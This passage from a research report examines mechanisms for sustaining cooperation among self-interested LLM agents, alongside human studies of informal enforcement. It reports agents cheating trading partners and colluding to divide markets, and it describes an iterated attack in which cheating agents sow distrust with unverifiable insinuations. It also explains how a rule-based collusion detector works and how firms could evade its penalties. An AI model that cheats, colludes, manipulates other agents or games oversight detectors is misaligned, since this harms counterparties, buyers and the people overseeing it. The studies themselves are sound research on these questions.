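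### Why mechanisms with the same guarantee gave different results

Tewolde and colleagues prove that most of these mechanisms can, in principle, support full cooperation. With a mediator, contracts, repeated play or the fuller reputation record, the players can reach any outcome that they all prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. They can do so in a subgame perfect equilibrium, where no player could gain by changing its own plan at any point in the game, including points that the players never reach if all goes well. Threats must therefore be credible. Repeated play and reputation also need a high enough chance of another round.

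The proof uses the same idea each time: cooperate as long as everyone has followed the plan, and otherwise return to the original equilibrium. The thinner reputation record, which can't show whether a defection was justified, supports cooperation only in a weaker sense, a Nash equilibrium, in which the threats need not be credible. (The experiment cut all records off after three rounds, and for shortened records the proof gives only the weaker result, even for repeated play.)

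The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. The mechanisms also differ in what agents have to work out in order to cooperate. Once a good contract is in force, an agent does best by cooperating whatever the others do. Only one agent has to design that contract, because the rest can vote for it. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection against any opponent, as did 94% in the public goods game.

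Under reputation, an agent has to guess how strangers will interpret its record. The models mentioned uncertainty about other players in 58% of their reputation decisions. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, and an agent that expects this treatment has little reason to earn a good record.

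These results don't show that reputation fails in general, because the agents received raw lists of moves and had no shared standard for judging them. Zhu and colleagues' reasoning models, which could read written descriptions of each other's conduct, usually helped strangers. Even in *CoopEval*, shorter records tended to produce more cooperation, so the amount of history the models had to interpret may have been part of the problem.

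### What happens when better-paid models spread

An operator that sees another model earning more may switch to it. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal shares of all six models and increasing the share of any model that earned more than average, over 1,000 steps. They could not do this for reputation, because each reputation game involved a changing set of partners.

Without a mechanism, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the most cooperative model, and the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With repeated play, a mediator or contracts, selection raised the average to at least 0.99. It mostly removed models that used the mechanism badly. Mediators did worse than contracts at first, mainly because models such as GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator when they should have.

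This qualifies the earlier argument that competition pushes operators to loosen their agents' restraints. Competition has that effect when agents gain more by defecting, but it favors cooperative agents once an outside mechanism makes cooperation more rewarding. However, the simulation selected only among six existing models, none built specifically to exploit the mechanisms.

### A market with a growing number of cheats

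Ng and Shen, in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested eight conditions in a setting closer to real trade. Eighteen agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, bartered three kinds of goods. Each agent could make only one kind. It lost 1 point for each unit it made and earned 3 points for each unit it consumed of the other two kinds. Stocks lost 20% every round, so hoarding was wasteful. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Ng and Shen told the agents that they had no loyalty to anyone and no duty to cooperate.

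In all conditions, agents could talk and remember how each partner had behaved. After 50 honest rounds, Ng and Shen added four programs that always cheated, then four more after round 100 and another eight after round 150. By the end, 16 of the 34 traders were cheaters. The table shows the points earned by the average honest agent.

| Condition | Main rule | Rounds 1–50 | 51–100 | 101–150 | 151–200 | Total |
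|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Carries out a trade for both sides if both delegate | 359 | 388 | 402 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents see reputation scores and can drop or seek partners | 339 | 342 | 335 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator | Warns, fines and suspends agents that meet fixed criteria | 318 | 316 | 336 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | No formal mechanism | 318 | 310 | 298 | 283 | 1,209 |
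| Contracts | A party that breaks a signed deal pays 6 points | 271 | 287 | 285 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Global reputation | Everyone sees each agent's score | 283 | 306 | 259 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Court | Victims can file complaints for 1 point | 206 | 242 | 214 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | An agent can pay 1 point to take 3 from another | 189 | 175 | 161 | 160 | 685 |

The mediator ranked first, and its advantage over communication alone grew as cheaters joined. Agents used it for 57.8% of their trades. No one cheated in the other trades, which suggests that agents traded directly only with partners they already trusted.

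Contracts came fifth in the market, although they had the best average in *CoopEval*, where one vote put a single contract in place for the whole game. In the market, two agents had to propose, review and sign a separate contract for each deal. Of 4,817 contracts, agents rejected 723 and let 725 expire, and they broke 708 of the 3,330 that came due. With contracts, agents completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk. Partners who would have delivered anyway gained little from the extra steps.

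The global reputation score had an obvious design flaw that made it slow to expose new cheats. Each new agent started with a perfect score of 1, and each trade moved the score only a tenth of the way toward 1 for success or 0 for cheating. An agent that cheated in every trade kept a score above 0.5 until its seventh. Network rewiring used the same kind of score but also let agents cut off bad partners, and it did much better.

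Ng and Shen blame the poor results of costly sanctions on agents that left the punishing to others, but that can't be the whole explanation. If nobody had punished, the market should have done about as well as with communication alone, yet it earned 129 points less even before any cheats arrived. Punishments among the honest agents, or fear of them, may have lowered earnings. It is also puzzling that agents rarely complained to the court, since a successful complaint cost 1 point and brought the victim 3 in compensation. Ng and Shen point to the fee and to the 2-point fine for invalid complaints.

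They then tried to break the mediated market with cheating agents that ran on the same language model and could talk. After six rounds of improving the attackers' instructions, the best attack cut honest agents' earnings by 13.3%, to 1,350 points. The attackers mentioned a real trade between two honest agents and hinted that one of them was saving its best offers for somebody else. The target could check that the trade had happened, but couldn't check the motive. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367.

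The market survived the attack, but Ng and Shen didn't run the same attack without a mediator, so it is unclear how much the mediator protected the market. They also ran each condition only once. The first version of the attack raised honest agents' earnings by 14%, supposedly because clumsy saboteurs acted as extra trading partners, though chance could also explain it. Rewiring, the regulator, contracts and global reputation all finished within 12% of communication alone, so they can't be ranked reliably. The mediator's 29% gain and the large losses under the court and costly sanctions are harder to dismiss as chance.

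### A public graph of penalties

Ng and Shen adapted their regulator from *Institutional AI*, in which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tried to stop two firms from dividing a market. Each round, each firm's agent chose how much of two products to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The agents could not message each other, but both saw past prices and quantities. In such a market, one firm can specialize in the first product and leave the second to its rival, which gives each firm a near-monopoly.

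The experiment compared three regimes. In one, the agents simply maximized profit. In another, their prompts contained a written constitution that prohibited collusion, dividing the market and holding back output, with no penalty for breaking it. The third used a governance graph, a public file that lists every status a firm can have and every permitted move between them:

- An active firm in good standing receives a warning if a detector finds signs of collusion.
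- If the signs persist, the firm pays a fine of 35% of its profit for the round, which can rise to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. For a firm earning $1,600, the three fines are $560, $1,200 and $1,600.
- As a last resort, the firm has to stop production for several rounds.
- Warnings and suspensions expire. Two rounds of better conduct earn a credit that lowers the fine by one level, and a firm can work its way back to good standing.

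The detector is an ordinary program with fixed thresholds. It checks whether firms change output in step or keep their outputs close for several rounds, whether one firm dominates a product, and whether a firm concentrates on one product. A second program applies the penalties. It can make only the moves listed in the graph and records each one in a permanent log. Every round, both firms read a notice with their status, their penalties and advice on how to recover.

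The design rests on the compliance condition, with the extra profit from collusion as the gain from the breach.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured collusion by comparing each market's concentration and specialization with their levels at the competitive equilibrium, where neither firm can gain by changing its output alone. Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares, which is 0.5 for an even split, 0.68 for shares of 80% and 20%, and 1 for a monopoly. Specialization measures how unevenly a firm divides its output between the products. For both, the table gives the excess over the competitive level as a fraction of that level. Together, the measures place each run in a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). Each regime had 90 runs, with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash playing against themselves and each other.

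| | No governance | Constitution in the prompt | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Excess concentration | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Excess specialization (more specialized firm) | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 |
| Total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

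The graph lowered the average tier for all six pairings of models. The constitution lowered it from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok played itself but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. The threat of penalties was not enough on its own, since 81 of the 90 governed runs involved at least one warning or penalty, for a total of 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

Two features of the design may make the graph look more effective than it is. First, its detector penalizes concentration and specialization, which are also the measures of success. A firm could avoid penalties and score better by making more of its weaker product, without any benefit to buyers. The lower profits don't establish that buyers benefited, because they may partly reflect the fines. Second, the notices advised firms to diversify, while the constitution gave no such feedback. Testing the notices without fines would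 show how much of the improvement came from the fines.

The graph does have one clear advantage over competition law because it requires no proof of an agreement. It can act on a pattern of output that two firms reached just by watching each other.

### Which layer did each condition test?

None of these conditions reproduces a layer exactly.

| Condition | Nearest layer | Where the match fails |
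|---|---|---|
| Constitution in the prompt | The agent itself | It had no training behind it, and the same prompt asked for maximum profit |
| Repeated play | The injured party | The victim saw every move and always knew who had made it |
| Reputation and rewiring | Peers | Software kept accurate records, and nobody could return under a new name |
| Costly sanctions | Peers | Software delivered each punishment and hid the punisher's identity |
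| Mediator | An organization | It was always honest and charged nothing |
| Regulator and governance graph | An organization or the law | Software saw the whole market and collected every fine |
| Court | The law | It ruled from a complete public record |
| Contracts | The law | Payment was automatic, with no dispute, delay or bankruptcy |

Self-regulation had the least chance to work, because the agents in all three experiments were told to maximize their own points or profit. Those in the market experiment were also told that they owed nobody anything. The results therefore show how well the other layers work when operators have not asked agents for any restraint.

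The match is worst for contracts and mediators, because no court or platform enforces agreements perfectly and for free. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that comparisons of mechanisms have mostly ignored what the mechanisms cost. In Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, agents averaged 1.84 points with contracts and 1.77 with repeated play. A charge of more than 0.07 points per agent and round, under 4% of what mutual cooperation earns, would make repeated play the better choice for partners who expect to meet again. The gap was larger in the public goods game, where agents averaged 1.44 points with contracts and 1.17 with repeated play.

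When enforcement is uncertain, the contract that transfers 2 points from a flooder to the victim deters flooding only if the victim can collect them more than half the time.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) studied contracts that nobody enforced. A customer's agent and a supplier's agent negotiated a catering contract in ordinary language, then carried it out over several weeks in which prices changed and food spoiled or got lost on the way. Depending on the model and setting, agents cheated a cooperative partner in 16% to 90% of episodes, even when the contract was easy to keep. Telling agents not to cheat, or giving them institutional incentives to comply, reduced the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents earned considerably less. The instruction worked much better than the constitution against collusion, perhaps because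 an agent can more easily recognize that it has missed a delivery than that it is gradually dividing a market with a rival.

The agents also wrote contracts that a court would struggle with. In one setting with high uncertainty, only three of nine pairs of models agreed on terms that benefited both sides, and agents rarely planned for mishaps unless told to. A matrix game avoids this problem because the contract only has to cover a few possible moves.

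Some of the perfect enforcement in these experiments may be possible in practice. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a program that checks each action against a signed formal contract before carrying it out. The program can hold a buyer's payment until the seller's agent proves the work is done, then release it without asking the buyer again. This works only for terms that a program can check. The buyer and seller still have to find someone they both trust to run the program, and a dishonest operator could abuse that trust, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues' cheating host did.

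## When informal control outperforms law among people

Courts are slow and expensive, so people who can enforce a bargain without them often do. Researchers have studied several groups that do this, including ranchers, whalers and diamond dealers. Their findings suggest what conditions a group must meet before informal control can replace the law, and some groups of AI agents come closer to meeting them than others.

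### Stray cattle in Shasta County

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining costs nothing, a rancher and a farmer will end up with the same fences and the same size of herd whether or not the law makes the rancher pay for crops that his cattle eat. Ellickson tested this in Shasta County because it had both rules. In "closed range" an owner had to pay for damage by stray cattle even if he had been careful, while in "open range" he generally owed nothing for accidental damage on unfenced land. The county's elected board could switch an area from open to closed, and in 1973 it closed 56 square miles.

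*Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson, 1986) draws on 73 interviews, most of them from the summer of 1982. Ellickson spoke to 28 landowners: 11 ranchers, 4 farmers and 13 owners of "ranchettes", small rural plots whose owners mostly earned their living elsewhere. The others included judges, lawyers, insurance adjusters and county officials. The sample was not random, because he looked for people who had been involved in disputes. He checked their accounts against court files and aerial photographs.

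Coase was right that the legal rule made no difference, but this was because neighbors ignored it rather than bargaining around it. Nearly everyone thought owners should keep their cattle off other people's land, whether the range was open or closed. Of 25 landowners, 21 knew which kind of range they lived in, but few knew more about the law than roughly which side "had the rights". Insurance adjusters who settled claims over stray cattle knew even less than the landowners about the boundaries between open and closed range.

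A landowner who found a stray cow would phone its owner, who was supposed to fetch it quickly and apologize. The landowner put up with minor damage. Ranchers sometimes fed a neighbor's animal for months, at a cost of perhaps $10 to $100, and didn't ask for the money. They could expect to be repaid in other ways, because neighbors also shared water, repaired fences and staffed the volunteer fire department together, and kept a rough mental account of who owed whom. One man lost hay worth $300 to $500 to the cattle of a rancher whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis. Ellis offered to replace the hay, but the neighbor declined, partly because he preferred to have Ellis in his debt.

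When two people deal with each other on several matters, a valuable agreement can help enforce a weak one. Suppose a rancher gains 1 point by neglecting his cattle, but then loses 0.5 points in every later season because his neighbor neglects hers. If δ is the chance of another season, he gains nothing overall from neglect when 0.5δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, so δ must be at least 0.67. Now suppose they also share water, and cheating on it gains him 1 point but loses him 2 points in every later season. If cheating on either matter ends cooperation on both, a rancher who cheats on both gains 2 points and loses 2.5 in every later season, so δ only has to be at least 0.44.

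Against owners who kept offending, residents had four kinds of response, which Ellickson lists in order of severity:

1. They helped themselves. They began with gossip, then might drive the animals to an inconvenient place or threaten to kill them.
2. They complained to county officials.
3. They asked for money without using a lawyer.
4. They made a formal legal claim.

The first step could be violent. Six landowners volunteered that they had threatened to kill stray animals, and Ellickson learned of two people who had shot some, although this was a crime in California. A rancher said he had castrated a neighbor's bull after a law enforcement official promised to have "deaf ears".

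In most years, nobody in the county sued over stray livestock. An adjuster for the company that insured most of the ranchers couldn't recall a single trespass claim by a rancher in 20 years. Ellickson found only two victims in the area he studied who had gone to a lawyer. One, who suspected that a newcomer had deliberately put cattle on his land and lied about it, got a small settlement. The other, Doug Heinz, sued Frank Ellis for $750. Ellis sued back for $11,500, accusing Heinz of shooting two cows, but Ellis's insurer eventually paid Heinz $400 to settle. Local people regarded all four men as outsiders or "odd ducks". Ellickson notes in his later work on associations that the norm against suing had an exception for ranchers whose animals were hit by vehicles on public highways.

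Gossip works poorly against people who do not care about their reputation, as Ellis's case shows. He had lived in the county for about a decade and cared little what people thought of him, so neighbors complained to the cattlemen's association, whose opinion he also ignored. He built three miles of fence, which cost perhaps $10,000, only after a county supervisor threatened to support closing the range. Within months his business had collapsed, and when he left the county he had his workers destroy the fence.

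In *Beastly Neighbors*, Yngvesson uses such episodes to challenge the picture of a close-knit community of equals. Ranchers had long-standing ties to each other and to officials, while the ranchette owners were mostly newcomers with few allies. She sees petitions, lawsuits and feuds as an ordinary part of life there. Her criticism doesn't undermine the finding that the liability rule had no visible effect on how neighbors settled ordinary trespasses. But it suggests that neighborliness worked best among people who could hurt each other about equally, and that the others needed the county's help.

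### Whalers and the whales they shared

Ellickson (1989), in *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*, turned the idea into a general prediction. A group is close-knit if its members' continuing relationships give each of them enough power and information to control the others informally. He argues that such a group tends to develop rules for everyday problems that maximize its members' total wealth by limiting losses from disputes and from missed opportunities to cooperate.

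His evidence comes from whaling crews, who often disputed who owned a whale that one crew had harpooned and another had caught. Off Greenland, British crews hunted slow, fairly docile right whales, and a whale belonged to a boat as long as a line connected the two. This rule left little to argue about. American crews often hunted sperm whales, which were faster and fiercer and could break a line or force a crew to cut it. They tended to award the whale to the first crew to harpoon it, provided that crew kept up the chase. This caused more arguments about what counted as a chase, but it rewarded the hardest part of the work. Near the Galápagos Islands, where sperm whales swam in large schools, a crew that had slowed a whale with a float split it equally with the crew that finally took it. The first crew to arrive could therefore slow many whales and leave some for others to finish.

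Ellickson admits that explaining rules after the fact is easy. He thinks his theory is better at identifying rules that no close-knit group would adopt, such as letting any ship take a whale that another ship had already secured.

The same whalers had no rule to limit the total catch, and they emptied one hunting ground after another. Ellickson offers two explanations. One is that a workable quota would have required scientific knowledge and worldwide monitoring, which informal groups are bad at providing. The other is that New England's whalers may have profited from taking the whales before competitors from elsewhere could, in which case their norm enriched them at everyone else's expense. In "The Irrelevance of Law," a review of Ellickson's 1991 book in *Reason*, the economist David Friedman adds a third. A catch limit does nothing until nearly everyone obeys it, but two captains gain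 from agreeing on who owns a harpooned whale even if no one else joins them, so an ownership rule can start small and spread.

The informal system also weakened as the industry declined. American whalers went more than a century without a reported court case over who owned a whale at sea. Five cases followed, all about whales from the Sea of Okhotsk, and the four that can be dated involved catches between 1852 and 1862. In two of the five, both sides came from New Bedford. Ellickson isn't sure of the cause, but captains who expected few further voyages had less to lose by cheating, as players do near the known end of a repeated game.

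### Diamond dealers and medieval merchants

Diamond dealers, unlike the ranchers, have written rules and judges of their own. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) describes the New York Diamond Dealers Club, which then had 2,000 members. A handshake and the words "mazel u'broche" (roughly, luck and blessing) made a deal binding. Sellers often gave buyers 30 or 60 days to pay, so the trade depended on promises. Members had to bring disputes with each other to the club and could lose their membership if they went to court instead.

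The club received about 150 disputes a year and settled an estimated 85% of them through compulsory conciliation. Arbitrators, who were dealers themselves, had to rule on the rest within ten days of the hearing. They kept the outcome secret if the loser paid promptly. If the loser didn't pay within ten working days, the club posted the decision and the member's photograph on its premises and informed the world's other diamond exchanges, which had agreed to enforce each other's judgments. It could also suspend the member, which was a serious threat because members handled about 80% of the rough diamonds entering the United States.

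The club counts as an organization, so this is formal control without the state, but it relied on the dealers' concern for their reputations. Bernstein argues that courts suited the dealers badly because lawsuits were slow and public, damages were uncertain, and many dealers couldn't easily borrow to cover the gap. She concludes that such a system lasts only as long as its members find it in their interest.

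Richman (2012), in *Norms and Law*, warns against treating all private settlements alike. People who bargain "in the shadow of the law" settle privately but know roughly what a court would order. Ordinary arbitration belongs here, because courts enforce the result. In "order without law", people rely on gossip, exclusion or even violence instead of courts. Richman puts trade systems such as the diamond dealers' in this second group. In his view, their main advantage is making people pay, and cheaper hearings matter less. New York courts would also enforce awards made by the diamond dealers' club, so the distinction is not perfectly sharp. According to Bernstein, however, winners rarely had to go to court, because a case would have made the loser's default public.

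The dealers' system has weakened since Bernstein studied it. Richman's *An Autopsy of Cooperation* reports that trust among the dealers has eroded in recent years, along with their confidence in the industry's arbitration.

Historians and economists disagree about a much older example, the Maghribi traders. These Jewish merchants did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century and left many letters in a Cairo synagogue. They relied on agents in distant ports, who could easily have kept the goods. The economist Avner Greif argued that the merchants formed a coalition in which an agent who cheated one of them lost the business of all. Klein (2008), in *Did Avner Greif Misread the Geniza Documents?*, summarizes the conditions in Greif's account as close social ties, repeated dealing and careful records.

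Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, re-examined the documents and found that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. They say the traders used courts to enforce agreements with their agents, although some also belonged to a network of trusted associates. In *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), Greif had replied to an earlier version of their paper, arguing that the law played only a marginal part in long-distance trade and that many of their legal cases were unrelated to such trade. Both sides therefore accept that there was some informal enforcement and some use of courts, but they disagree about how much of each. Until that is settled, the Maghribi traders are weak evidence that a market spread over long distances can work without law.

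### Groups that choose their own penalties

Field studies can't show how the same people would have behaved under other rules. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, compared different rules in the laboratory. People in groups of eight repeatedly decided how many tokens to invest in a shared resource that became less productive when overused. Some groups could talk, some could pay a fee to fine a member, and some could do both. The table shows their earnings from the resource as a share of the maximum.

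| | Before fees and fines | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talking, no fines | 21% | 21% |
| Fines only | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| Repeated discussions | 73% | 73% |
| One discussion, fines imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion, fines chosen by the group | 93% | 90% |

Fines without an agreement left people worse off than no fines. People who had never discussed a limit had no common idea of who deserved a fine. Groups that talked and then adopted fines hardly needed them, since members broke their agreements only 4% of the time. Groups that had the option of fines but rejected it broke their agreements 42% of the time and earned 56% of the maximum. Some of that difference may reflect the kind of group that votes for fines, because the experimenters did not assign fines at random.

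In *State or Nature?*, Kamei, Putterman and Tyran (2015) let groups vote between punishing each other informally and a formal scheme whose penalties they set themselves. The formal scheme was popular and worked well when it cost nothing to set up. When it had a fixed cost, informal punishment was both more popular and more efficient. A fixed cost matters because it reduces the gain from cooperation. In the four-person public goods game described earlier, full cooperation earns each player 12 extra tokens per round, so a formal scheme that charged each player 5 tokens per round would use up more than 40% of that gain, even if nobody was punished.

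### Why gossip stops working in a large market

A fixed cost is easier to bear when many people share it, while gossip gets weaker as a group grows. Avinash Dixit modeled this in *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement* (2003) with traders who live around a circle. They meet distant partners less often than near ones but gain more from trading with them, and news of cheating is less likely to reach people far away. In a small enough world, everybody trades honestly. Beyond a certain size, only close neighbors trade honestly with each other, and further growth tends to shrink the distance over which they do so.

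A simplified version with the shared data service shows the mechanism. An agent that deals with strangers has reason to keep to the limit only if its next partner has more than a 50% chance of knowing its record. Suppose news of a breach reaches each of the 50 agents closest to the victim with a chance of 90%, and everyone else with a chance of 10%. If the next partner could be any of *N* agents, the chance that it knows is

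(50 × 0.9 + (*N* − 50) × 0.1) / *N* = 0.1 + 40/*N*

This is 90% in a market of 50 agents, 50% in a market of 100 and 30% in a market of 200. Flooding therefore becomes worthwhile once the market has more than 100 agents.

Now suppose a court catches every breach and costs 300 points per round, however many agents use it. If it raises each agent's earnings from 1 point to 2, it is worth having only with more than 300 agents. A market of 200 is already too big for gossip to work, but a court there would add only 200 points per round, less than it costs. Dixit's model also implies that costly outside enforcement is worthwhile only when the trading world is large enough.

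### Which groups of agents could do the same

Four conditions recur in these cases: members deal with each other repeatedly, share information about breaches, can't easily leave, and do little harm to outsiders.

Agents that trade every day for the same few firms deal with each other often enough for informal control. An agent hired for a single job doesn't, although its operator might return. Even regular partners usually lack the many-sided relationships that neighbors have in Shasta County. A purchasing agent can't make up for a late payment with a different kind of favor unless the operators let it offset one kind of debt against another.

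Agents could spread information about breaches better than people do. The size limit in the example exists because only 10% of distant agents hear about a breach. If 50% did, the chance that the next partner knows would be 0.5 + 20/*N*, which stays above one half however large the market grows. Software can send a record to a million agents as easily as to ten. But agents also need to be able to believe the record, and nearly all ratings on the public blockchains described earlier came without evidence of a payment or task. Agents also need to agree on what counts as a breach, and the groups that fined each other without talking did not agree on this.

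Easy exit is a bigger problem. Frank Ellis moved his family 100 miles away from his neighbors only after his business had collapsed, whereas an operator can register a new agent in minutes. Panther describes economic models in which partners discourage each other from leaving by starting with small deals and building up slowly. A cheat then has to start again with small deals elsewhere. Two operators' agents could do this without any platform, for example by starting with $10 orders and doubling the size after every ten that go well. It takes 70 successful orders to get from $10 to $1,280, so an established relationship becomes worth keeping. In a separate model in Panther's survey, anyone who cheats a partner has to fall back on the open market. The better that market gets, the less a cheat loses, so marketplaces that make it easy to find new suppliers can undermine relationships that used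 to enforce themselves.

When informal control harms outsiders, it can still work within the group, but its success is undesirable. Whalers, for example, efficiently divided a shrinking stock of whales. Agents that share a data service fairly may still overload a network that belongs to somebody else, and sellers' agents that keep their promises to each other may be running a cartel. Group members don't include outsiders' losses in the mental accounts they keep with each other.

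A closed network where the agents of a dozen identified manufacturers and suppliers trade daily comes closest to meeting all four conditions, provided the firms aren't competitors who could fix prices together. An open marketplace with hundreds of thousands of easily created identities meets hardly any of them. Platforms with stable membership fall in between. They resemble the diamond club more than the ranchers, and probably need written rules and the power to suspend members, as the club has.

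Even in the favorable case, only part of the ranchers' system carries over to AI agents. Agents can warn each other about a bad partner or stop trading with it, and Zhu and colleagues' reasoning models responded to that kind of gossip. But the ranchers also had family reputations to protect, and they backed their gossip with the threat of killing an offender's cow. An agent's nearest equivalent would be sabotaging the offender's systems, which could expose its operator to prosecution and start the kind of feud that Anthropic's three programming agents fell into.

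## How formal rules weaken or strengthen informal control

Groups that control their members informally usually also have laws or written rules to follow, and one kind of control affects the other. A fine or a court can support or damage the trust between trading partners. Economists call one form of damage crowding out, in which a formal rule or penalty makes people less willing to comply voluntarily.

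### A fine at the day-care center

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 20-week study of ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. The centers closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents came late. The contract set no penalty for lateness. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centers announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who arrived ten or more minutes late. Twelve weeks later, they canceled it without explanation. The table gives the average number of late pickups per center per week.

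| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. The compliance condition can explain why such a small fine might not deter lateness, since a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. But it can't explain the increase, because even a small fine makes lateness more expensive.

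Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say that their data can't rule out either. One is that parents who were often late might have feared that the center would expel their child, until the 10-shekel fine suggested that it was unlikely to do anything worse. They would have had no reason to change their minds when the fine ended. The other is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favor they shouldn't abuse, and the fine led them to see it as a service they could buy. This explains the last four weeks, after the fine ended, only if people go on treating a favor as a service once it has had a price.

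Later evidence shows that the effect is far from universal. When researchers described the Haifa case to people online, respondents predicted that they would be late less if there were a fine, though people may predict their own behavior badly. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine went up. Those drivers already faced a fine, so the increase could not turn a favor into a paid service.

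The closest real-life comparison is Asnières-sur-Seine, a French town that began fining parents for late pickups in 2013. Late pickups fell from about 159 a month to 96, according to *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014). The town had involved parents in designing the fine and had explained how lateness burdened the staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income. The town could also exclude a child as a last resort, so parents had no reason to think the fine was the worst that could happen. All 32 centers introduced the fine together, so there was no comparison group. Lateness was also much rarer there before the fine, at about 0.6% of pickups compared with nearly 5% in Haifa.

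Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, tried to isolate the price effect. Participants could keep their pay without doing the task they had agreed to, but this left a partner with extra work. A fine paid to the partner made no difference on average, but people who cared about others complied less and selfish people complied more. When the fine went to the experimenter instead, the people who cared about others complied more, presumably because they no longer felt they were compensating the partner. This is another reason to destroy an agent's forfeited deposit rather than pay it to the victim, at least if the people who run the agent react the same way.

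### A quota in the forest

A weakly enforced rule can displace restraint that people already show. Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999), in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, tested this with 112 villagers in rural Colombia, in groups of eight. In each round, each villager chose to spend zero to eight months collecting firewood. Collecting paid the individual but eroded the soil and dirtied everyone's water. Groups did best if each member collected for one month. Purely selfish players would have settled at six months each and earned 24% of the maximum, but the villagers averaged a little over four months.

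After at least eight rounds, five of the groups came under a quota of one month. A monitor audited each villager with a probability of 1/16 and deducted 100 points for every month over the quota, so the average penalty for an extra month was 6.25 points. With this penalty, selfish players would have cut back from six months to five. The other nine groups had no quota, but their members could talk for three minutes between rounds.

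In the first round under the quota, the average time spent collecting fell below two months. It then climbed as villagers learned how weak the enforcement was, and in the last three rounds it was 4.1 months, about the same as before the quota. Four of the five groups ended up playing almost exactly as selfish players would. Their members earned 296 points per round, compared with 373 just before the quota. Fines probably explain only part of that loss, since a villager who collected for five months could expect to pay 25 points. The fifth group earned 641 points per round, almost the maximum of 645. In the groups that could talk, the average time spent collecting fell from 4.4 months to 3.5 and stayed there.

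Five groups are too few to show how often a quota has either effect. No group continued under the old rules, so experience with the game may account for some of the change. The result still fits Ostrom, Walker and Gardner's experiment, in which groups that discussed a limit and chose their own fines rarely broke their agreements. The Colombian villagers had no say in the quota and couldn't discuss it.

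### A better fallback makes a breach cheaper

A formal rule can also undermine a relationship without changing anyone's attitude. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) analyzes a firm that promises a worker a bonus for qualities that only a supervisor can judge, such as cooperation. No court can enforce the promise. The firm keeps it because a cheated worker would not trust the firm again, and the firm would then have to rely on a contract tied to something measurable, such as the quantity produced. The better that contract works, the less the firm loses by cheating. If it works well enough, the worker has no reason to believe the promise.

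The shared data service shows how this can leave both sides worse off. Suppose that after one agent floods the service, the two stop trusting each other and turn to a platform's formal contract. Under that contract each earns *f* points per round, instead of the 1 point they would earn by flooding each other. Keeping to the limit pays if

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ*f*/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(3 − *f*). The table applies this to two agents with a 60% chance of another round.

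| Formal contract | Earnings after a breakdown (*f*) | δ needed for trust | Earnings per round at δ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Mediocre, used only instead of trust | 1.5 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| Good, used only instead of trust | 1.9 | 0.91 | 1.9 |
| Mediocre, in force from the start | 1.5 | 0.50 | 2 |

The mediocre contract lowers each agent's payoff by half a point per round because it makes the threat of a breakdown too weak to support trust. Hermalin, Li and Naughton (2011) find this pattern in *The Ties That Bond*, which models two firms and an unreliable court. If the firms have to choose between trust and formal contracts, a mediocre legal system is often worse than either a bad or an excellent one.

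The last row shows a possible result of using both together. If the contract applies from the first round and takes an average of 0.5 points from an agent that floods, the immediate gain from flooding falls from 1 point to 0.5. This offsets the effect of the better fallback and brings the threshold back to 0.5. Hermalin and colleagues likewise find that a better court can support trust by raising the immediate penalty for a breach. A platform should therefore be careful about offering contracts only as a fallback for agents whose cooperation has broken down.

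### Contracts and trust together

Baker and colleagues also find cases in which neither a formal contract nor an informal promise would be profitable alone, but a combination of the two is. Better measurement can make the relationship more valuable, so the firm has more to lose by breaking its promise.

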